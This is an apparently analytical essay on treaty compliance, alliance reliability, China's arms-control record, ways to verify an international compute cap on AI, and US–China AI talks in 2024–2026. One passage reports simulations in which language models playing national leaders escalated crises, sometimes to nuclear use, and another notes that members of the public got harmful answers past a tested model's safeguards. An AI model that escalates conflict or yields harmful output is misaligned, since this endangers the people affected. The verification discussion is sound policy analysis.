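Governments choose which agreements to join, so compliance rates are hard to interpret. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because an agreement requires little more than they would have done without it. They expected deeper agreements, which require larger changes in behavior, to need real penalties because states have more reason to cheat on them.

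Two hypothetical countries each consider 100 agreements. Sixty require only what the country would do anyway, and 40 require changes it would not otherwise make. A cautious country signs only the first 60 and keeps them all. An ambitious one signs all 100, and keeps the first 60 and half of the others. The cautious country's compliance rate is 100% and the ambitious one's is 80%, but the agreements changed only the ambitious country's behavior, in 20 cases.

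Democracies do seem to be cautious in this way. Chiba and colleagues studied 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. In 32% of them, the members promised only to consult each other in a crisis, and this was more common when more founding members were democracies. Of the 260 alliances with a promise of defence, 45% limited it to particular enemies, places or circumstances, and democracies were again more likely to set such limits. Both results held when Chiba and colleagues left out NATO or all Cold War alliances, though the result on limits was weaker when they considered only whether an alliance had any democratic member.

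A 1912 agreement between Britain and France shows why a leader might want this. Their armed forces could plan to fight together, but either government could stay out of the other's war without breaking the agreement. A leader who expects serious consequences for breaking a promise has a good reason to promise less. But an enemy can also read the agreement, and may decide that the ally will stay out of a war.

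This caution might explain some of the disagreement among the alliance studies. Counting every failure to fight as a broken promise makes democracies look unreliable, because they more often promised something short of fighting. Counting only failures to meet actual obligations corrects this, but democracies may then look reliable partly because they avoided promises that were hard to keep.

Whether this matters depends on what a partner wants from the agreement. A government deciding whether to rely on an ally may not care whether the ally keeps its word out of interest or fear of its voters. Chiba and colleagues point out that if a state expects to suffer consequences for breaking its promises, its signature is better evidence of what it will do. But a government that wants an agreement to change a rival's behaviour gains nothing from a promise to do what the rival would have done anyway.

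### Do foreign governments discount American promises?

If the two American parties want increasingly different foreign policies, a promise from one of them is worth less to a foreign government. Suppose each presidential election has a 50% chance of changing the party in power. A president from the party that made an agreement always keeps it, and one from the other party keeps it 95% of the time. The agreement then has a 93% chance of surviving three elections. If presidents from the other party keep it only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 51%. The chance of surviving just one election falls less, from about 98% to 80%, so polarization damages long commitments most.

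In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), Rachel Myrick argues that extreme polarization erodes the advantages democracies used to have, because policy changes more from one government to the next and politicians punish broken commitments only when the other party breaks them. In her earlier survey experiment in Britain, people judged relations with the United States more negatively after reading about American polarization. That result does not show that foreign governments would refuse an agreement because of polarization.

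Iran provides more direct evidence. In talks to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, its negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, and the Biden administration said it could not give one. Yet Iran signed another political commitment with Trump in June 2026. A government at war may have to accept an American promise even if it has little faith in it.

IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, even though Biden had pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland may have doubted him, but it might have wanted a larger army even if it trusted him completely, because Russia had shown that it was willing to invade a neighbour.

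Studies of withdrawal don't provide a simple test either. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. They found that states tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and that nationalism was not the main cause. Partners who understand this should ask which American commitments the next president will dislike, and need not discount them all equally.

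Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that an ally may welcome the United States' failure to defend another ally if it fears a wider war more than abandonment. People often assume that such a failure would cost the United States the confidence of all its other allies. In the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, however, several American allies worried more that Washington would fight over small islands than that it would give them up.

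Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, warns against reading too much into dramatic changes of president. Most American alliances have survived all of them. The evidence as a whole suggests that foreign governments have good reason to doubt American commitments that one party opposes and a president can end alone. There is much less evidence that they discount American promises in general.

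### Who can hold a dictator to his word?

Jessica Weeks argues that some dictators face audience costs much like elected leaders do, because other senior officials can remove them. Soviet leaders dismissed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 partly because of how he had handled the Cuban missile crisis. But a dictator who controls the careers of all the officials around him has little to fear from them.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a symposium that was very sceptical of arms control. Susan Koch, a former official, said there that authoritarian governments are more likely to violate agreements because they are secretive and accountable only to themselves. She drew on four cases: Germany after the First World War, a Soviet radar that broke the ABM Treaty, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the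 Soviet case ended well. Moscow admitted the violation and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless.

These cases cannot support a comparison with democracies, because Koch chose only violations. Germany is also an awkward example, because it was already evading the Treaty of Versailles limits as a democracy in the 1920s, and the victors had imposed those limits on it. Koch's other conclusion seems better founded. In three of the four cases, the violator cared far more about getting the weapons than the other side cared about stopping it, which could happen under any kind of government.

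China has moved towards the less constrained kind of dictatorship. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, its senior leaders gradually adopted a more collective system, with term limits and fairly regular retirements. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. By early 2026, his purges had reached most of the generals on the commission that runs the armed forces, including its senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. Outsiders know little about what officials say to Xi in private, but few of those officials seem able to threaten his position.

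Even without competitive elections, public opinion may partly constrain China's leaders. In survey experiments in China, published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that people disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force. They also approved of tough but vague talk, even when nothing followed. This suggests that leaders would lose some public support by backing down in a dispute. The experiments don't show whether they would lose support for breaking an arms control agreement, which Chinese citizens might never hear about.

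China's national legislature adds little to the credibility of the country's promises, because the Communist Party controls the legislature. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and the legislature has still not ratified it, but observers don't generally attribute the delay to legislators resisting Xi.

So a promise from Xi may last as long as he stays in power, since no election will replace him. What happens to it after he leaves is harder to predict than in a democracy. He has no publicly known successor, and the research on changes of leader suggests that a successor with different backers would find it easier to abandon his agreements.

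### China's record

China has accepted few limits on its own forces, so its compliance record is thin. Much of it concerns exports and border agreements:

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pledges in 1992 and 2000 to restrict missile exports | The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 and 2001 over transfers to Pakistan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined in 1992 | A state company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium; China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities without international inspections |
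| Test ban treaty, signed in 1996 but not ratified | No announced test since July 1996; in February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied |
| 1993 and 1996 agreements with India to limit forces near their disputed border | India accused China of breaking them in 2020, when a clash killed at least 24 soldiers; China blamed India |
| 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit forces near their borders | No comparable dispute |

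Some of the export cases may reflect a government's weak control over its companies more than bad faith. American officials decided in 1996 that they had no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale of the magnets. Weak control would leave a partner just as exposed as bad faith, but it calls for a different remedy. China published formal controls on missile exports in 2002, which at least gave officials a legal basis for stopping a company.

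A 2015 pledge on hacking shows how hard it is to tell whether a promise had any effect. Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack trade secrets to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, more than a year before the pledge. In 2018, a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was no longer keeping to the agreement. Xi may have promised to stop hacking that he was already reducing for other reasons, including a reorganisation of the armed forces, and it may have resumed when those reasons no longer applied.

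The 1997 border agreement is the most encouraging case. It restricts troops and weapons within 100 kilometres of the border and lets each side inspect the other. The export pledges, by contrast, had no inspections, and Chinese companies could profit by ignoring them. But China was also on increasingly good terms with Russia, and had much less reason to cheat on their shared border than on its disputed border with India.

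## What would states have to take on trust in an agreement to limit AI?

Inspectors can count the troops and weapons that China's 1997 border agreement limits. AI systems are software, which a government can copy, move or change without outsiders noticing, so an agreement to limit them could require each side to take more on trust. How much more depends on what the agreement covers and what inspectors can see.

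### Four kinds of agreement

Proposals range from a promise to report accidents to a limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system.

| Kind of agreement | What the other side needs to observe | What a successful violation would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether a serious accident happened that nobody reported | Less embarrassment, and time to fix a weakness in private |
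| Shared testing rules | Whether the tested system is the one in use, and whether the tests were thorough | Earlier use of a system that the rules might have blocked |
| Limits on military uses | How weapons software behaves in real operations | Faster or more independent weapons in a war |
| Cap on training compute | Where the advanced chips are and what they are computing | Possibly a more capable AI system than any rival has |

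Incident notification requires the least trust because states usually gain little by hiding an accident. But if a state does hide one, outsiders may have little chance of finding out. In 1986, a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but an AI accident inside one company's computers might leave no trace abroad. States may also find it hard to believe the notifications they receive. A government that blames an AI system for breaking into a rival's networks is asking the rival to accept that nobody ordered the attack.

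Limits on military uses would address a more direct danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a proposal to ban weapons that operate without human involvement. It also describes experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and the escalation was occasionally violent or nuclear. The experiments are weak evidence about current military systems because the models are now old and the crises were invented. A ban would be hard to check because a drone that waits for a person to approve each attack can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update might turn one into the other.

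Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control of this kind, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without restricting any side's weapons.

A cap on compute is the most ambitious of the four. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) takes its version from a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

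A cap on training compute would slow AI development without stopping it, because developers could still improve their data and methods. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a system trained at the cap would match one that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that it restrained them less each year.

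### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could often gain by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Such agreements are rare, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere.

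If inspectors caught every violation immediately, the other side could respond as quickly as it would without an agreement, so the trust threshold would fall to zero. States refuse this much inspection because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches for signs of it. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, secret cheating does not pay when:

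[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *k* is the cost of that work. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught first. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects work that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

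Suppose *λ* is 10%, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 50. The expected gain from cheating is 4, and monitors need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If a more powerful weapon raises *G* to 80, the expected gain rises to 7 and monitors need at least a two-in-three chance. Monitoring can be imperfect, but it must be better when a state would gain more from cheating.

The inspected state's security sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat would also expose many of the inspected state's defences. The inspecting state might then do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it had learned, than by keeping the agreement. The two states could still limit the weaker weapon, with a detection rate between a third and a half, but no level of inspection would work for the stronger one. Coe and Vaynman call this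 the transparency–security trade-off.

Inspection reduces the trust that the inspecting state needs, but it requires some trust from the inspected state. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them after sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so inspecting them could endanger him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

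Iraq's obstruction of monitoring was weaker evidence that it was hiding weapons than American officials believed. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model, a state without an agreement refuses monitoring to protect its position in a conflict, whether or not its rival already knows it is arming.

Negotiators can sometimes find a form of inspection that reveals fewer secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors for what became the INF Treaty be allowed to visit missile sites "anytime anywhere". It later decided that this would expose too many of its own secrets. The final treaty restricted where inspectors could go, and used sensors that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz describe a neutron detector that distinguished between two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside.

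Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They give domestic politics a smaller role, arguing that hawks can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. The American record only partly fits this argument. New START had much stronger inspections than SORT but met far more opposition in the Senate, and George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty for reasons that had little to do with Russian cheating. The trade-off seems to explain why states sign so few agreements better than why they leave them.

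Jane Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. She argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible between enemies (summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, 2026).

### Is AI the hardest case?

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling AI "dual-use" explains little by itself. Political scientists who compared 24 weapons technologies found it more useful to ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will learn more secrets in the process if the technology is widely used.

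| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and recent satellites: almost no agreements |

Satellites moved from the easiest group to the hardest. When states agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, American intelligence could tell military satellites from scientific ones, and the treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the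 shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Limits on missiles, by contrast, became easier to verify without inspections. In 1964, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as part of a proposed missile freeze, because the same rockets and launch pads were used for both missiles and space launches. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space-launch pads, and SALT I needed no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to better satellite photography, but both changes probably helped.

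The researchers expect AI to fall into the hardest group. Its military purpose may be visible only in the software, and it will have uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. States reached an agreement on only one of the five technologies in that group, biological weapons, and that ban had no good way to detect the enormous Soviet violation.

This warning is reasonable but goes beyond the researchers' evidence. They had only five cases and had to judge for themselves which group each technology belonged in. They also excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI largely does, because states have less to gain from limiting them.

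The prediction is also more convincing for software than for chips. Agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons rely heavily on monitoring the material for a bomb, which is easier to find than a weapon design. A compute cap would likewise rely on monitoring the equipment needed to train a powerful system. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, whereas a data centre may hold the secrets of many businesses and perhaps of the armed forces. Monitoring chips makes cheating easier to detect but does less to protect those secrets.

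A compute cap would spare inspectors from deciding whether an AI system was civilian or military, because it would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have made limits on armies easier to check between the world wars by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. Governments considering a compute cap would likewise have to weigh easier inspection against the lost benefits of larger civilian AI systems.

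Another option is to limit what states do with AI, for example by banning AI attacks on power grids. Other states would then need to observe only the effects, without inspecting any software. This suits agreements on military use better than preventing a disastrous system from existing, because states could respond only after the damage was done.

### How could inspectors check a compute cap?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They assumed that whoever cheated would have the resources of a powerful government. They estimated that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but those estimates are almost two years old.

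| Method | Readiness | What it may leave unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and visiting data centres | Could start immediately if governments allowed access | Undeclared chips, and what declared chips are computing |
| Chips that report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering | Chips without the feature, and what any chip is computing |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust | Work outside the sample |
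| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology, plus access | Work small enough for one group |
| Secure processors attached to chips | In 2024, less than two years to design and test one version | Chips without the processor |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Anything insiders do not know or are afraid to reveal |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Available now | Activity inside buildings, and small or scattered sites |

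Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a training run can be split across several sites and a small site may be hard to find. Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors could record new ones at the factory. Existing chips are a bigger problem. If a country had a million of them and the first count missed 3%, 30,000 chips would be untracked from the start.

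Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work and let inspectors check parts of it, to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The remaining 360,000 would be too few for a violation that needed 5 million. But 20 such centres would together have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors can't judge each centre separately.

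A trusted centre could check the register by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results. This would expose the work to whoever ran the centre. Coe and Vaynman see the same weakness in third-party inspectors. Such inspectors can report only whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret, but both sides must believe that the inspectors are impartial and that none of them is a spy.

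Limiting the flow of data between chips looks more promising because inspectors would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything outside. These chips could answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run. As with the INF sensors, inspectors would learn little beyond whether the equipment was suitable for a banned activity.

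Scher and Thiergart are optimistic partly because more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can visit a data centre and put cameras in it do not need chips that report their own location. But Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that rivals will refuse such access. The most useful research may therefore be on methods that reveal less than a visit would, even if they catch no more cheating.

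Whistleblowers could reveal almost any kind of violation, but they would probably help China more than the United States, because an American engineer could go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would have fewer places to go and more to fear. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War. The United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it wanted inspections, which the more closed Soviet Union resisted.

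Shared testing rules would need different methods of verification. A secure area on a chip can run software that both governments have approved, while keeping each government's secrets from the other. This could help prove that the AI system in use is the one that was tested, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful government.

A state could know that the right system passed a test without knowing whether the test was good enough. Finke describes one AI system that testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to misuse. None of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

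### The case against verification

Fujimoto and Benz support arms control but think its present tools cannot handle AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research into how these systems work internally has not yet produced conclusions that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may change faster than governments can negotiate.

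This objection is strongest against testing rules and military limits, which depend on how software will behave. It is weaker against a compute cap, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart chose compute partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a rule they can check and one that targets the danger more directly.

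Sceptics can also point to past cheating. Germany and Japan violated their arms control commitments between the world wars, as Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. He argues that states use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. The United States and Britain, for example, made Japan accept a naval ratio of six to their ten. China might suspect that a compute cap had a similar purpose, especially if American companies could use better methods to stay ahead under an equal limit.

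How much cheating matters depends on how powerful AI could become. People who think a slightly larger training run could give one country a decisive advantage have the strongest reason to want a cap, but they also need the strictest verification. Those who expect only a modest advantage can accept weaker checks, but may not think the agreement is worth the trouble. Americans had the same disagreement when they debated the hydrogen bomb.

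A higher cap would reduce this problem. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons make less difference to a state that already has many. Similarly, a cap close to what companies already use would be easier to verify than one that forced deep cuts, if a small violation brought less advantage under the higher cap.

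Detecting a violation is useless if nobody responds. NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States kept to it for about five years after first accusing Russia of cheating, and a delay that long could make an AI agreement worthless.

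International punishment would not be easy to arrange either. Finke says violations of an ordinary agreement might lead to sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto enforcement against itself. Some researchers have suggested giving each party a digital key that it could withhold to stop the others' AI infrastructure from working. Finke hopes for something like this but assumes it will not exist. Without it, he expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

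### Leaving the agreement or raising the cap

A state that complies with an agreement now may still leave it later. Finke therefore asks how a cap on computing power should end, and separates the conditions for raising the cap from those for ending the whole agreement. He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found no good model. They mostly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave, and none specified how to tell whether the treaty had achieved its purpose.

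The 2025 draft agreement would look for a consensus that methods of controlling extremely capable AI work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Finke compares several possible conditions:

| Condition for raising the cap | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Nobody can dispute it | AI may be no safer, and companies can prepare to race when the cap ends |
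| No serious AI accidents for a period | Fairly easy to check | Someone could cause an accident to keep the cap, and weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones |
| An expert council judges that the risk has fallen | Can address the danger directly | Governments may reject its judgement |
| A global AI project exists | Could reduce pressure to race | Needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |

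Governments may not be able to choose a good condition when they sign. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions and keeps the cap in force while it does so. The parties would have to approve the organisation's proposals, so it could not raise the cap against their wishes.

Finke would also let a member leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. He based the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The members would need to be free of the cap before this country could overtake them. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of the largest kind was 12 months, but one company had finished a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke chose four months.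 This is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

A right to withdraw protects the state that leaves, but its partner needs enough time to respond. Four months' notice might be enough, because data centres would still exist under a compute cap and their owners could switch them to larger training runs fairly quickly. A country that had destroyed its missiles would need much longer to replace them. But a government planning to leave could improve its data and training methods before giving notice, without breaking the cap, and would then start ahead.

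The four-month figure also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent a build-up outside the agreement. If they could monitor chips worldwide, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If construction became faster, the period would need to be shorter, by Finke's reasoning.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, an odd example because that treaty let members end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so. Even without the clause, a determined state might still leave. International law sometimes lets a state leave an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's progress in AI might qualify.

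Under his proposal, if the parties could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. As with New START, a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them.

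## How much trust have the United States and China built over AI?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they had not agreed to limit AI. Talks and a warning channel require less trust than testing rules, military limits or a compute cap would. An American official said the two presidents had reached an understanding about AI in military decisions, but neither government had put it in writing.

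### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them at a summit near San Francisco. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round under Biden. The meeting itself is weak evidence of trust, because even a government with no intention of accepting limits would have gone to learn what worried its rival.

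Biden and Xi made a little more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden conceded nothing, because the United States, Britain and France had all said this in 2022. Xi conceded a little, since China had declined to endorse a document with similar wording two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul.

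The Lima statement was weak evidence of good intentions. Even an aggressive leader wants to decide for himself whether to start a nuclear war, so an insincere government would probably have agreed to human control too. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, and a system that gave an officer two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would arguably comply. But the statement did put a shared interest on record.

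Official contact resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu (2026) compared what the two governments published about the visit and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The AI agreement that followed in September was similarly ambiguous.

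### The September agreement in two versions

The two countries' lead trade negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, held the first AI session during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. Xi then visited the White House, and each government published its own summary of the results.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The Chinese version below combines a commerce ministry statement from Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* with foreign ministry comments from Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

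| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November | Before the end of November |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Global rules | Talks must not "drift toward global governance" | The United Nations should have a central role in global governance |

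The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it valued and respected the American wording, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The name itself hardly matters, but if two governments can leave a summit with different accounts of something this simple, they could easily do the same with an important promise.

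The disagreement over global rules is more serious. The Chinese spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance, while Kratsios said that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". China may therefore see the talks as a first step towards a kind of global governance that the United States has already ruled out.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

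Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, one advantage of handing AI to the trade negotiators is that they meet often and already have a fairly stable relationship. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States, but only by two months, and the next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

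### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

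Trump met Xi nine days later in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

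VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. According to Xinhua, China's official news agency, Xi told Trump more generally that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This is consistent with what Bessent said but does not confirm that Xi made any promise about the armed forces.

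That day, the leaders did issue a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). That wording dates from 1985, so it needed little negotiation. A sentence on military AI would have needed much more, because Bessent's description can mean very different things.

A rule that people must take part in *any* military decision that AI makes would bar warships from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, as some have been able to do for decades. But Bessent also said that "no major military operation" should start without a person's involvement, and both armed forces probably meet that standard already. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans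 in charge of military AI*.

The US and Chinese armed forces are both giving AI a larger role. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their adversaries. He supports the Shenzhen understanding because he thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions they must make themselves.

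Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Whether it took place is unconfirmed, and neither government is known to have announced any results.

### How much should these steps have raised trust?

None of the steps so far is much of a costly signal, because an insincere government could have taken each of them too.

| Step | What it cost | Would an insincere government do it? | Can the other side check it? |
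|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Almost nothing | Yes, to learn about its rival | There was no promise to check |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Very little | Probably | No |
| Regular dialogue, 2026 | Perhaps some criticism at home | Yes | Only whether officials attend |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Nothing until a government has to report an incident | Yes, and it could then stay silent | Sometimes, if an incident does damage abroad |
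| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Nothing, on the narrow reading | Yes | No |
| Exchange of testing methods, planned | Possibly some secrets | Yes, if it could share only what is already public | Partly, by trying the methods |

Suppose trust starts at 0.4, as in some earlier examples, and that every sincere government and nine in ten insincere ones would have agreed to the dialogue. The agreement should then raise trust only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.54), or about 0.43.

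Using the incident channel could be a much stronger signal. For example, one government might warn the other that an AI system from its own country has broken into a hospital's computers, even though the warning would be embarrassing and might reveal a weakness. If seven in ten sincere governments would send such a warning but only one in ten insincere ones would, a warning should raise trust from 0.4 to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.06), or about 0.82. The channel's value as a signal therefore depends on whether a government ever uses it to report something it could have hidden.

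### Chips, copied models and the race

Other American and Chinese actions have probably reduced trust more than the talks have built it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent's own department wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China can still buy the H200, a less advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, under licence, though Bessent said it was ordering few of them.

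The controls are a clear example of the security dilemma. A government might restrict chips only to protect itself from Chinese weapons, or it might do so to keep China weak. The Chinese government cannot easily tell which motive it is facing, and the controls slow its companies down either way.

American companies and officials have their own complaints. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its Claude models. Such accusations make it harder to share testing methods, because a detailed test can also help a competitor train its model. Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property was expected to be on the agenda for the September summit.

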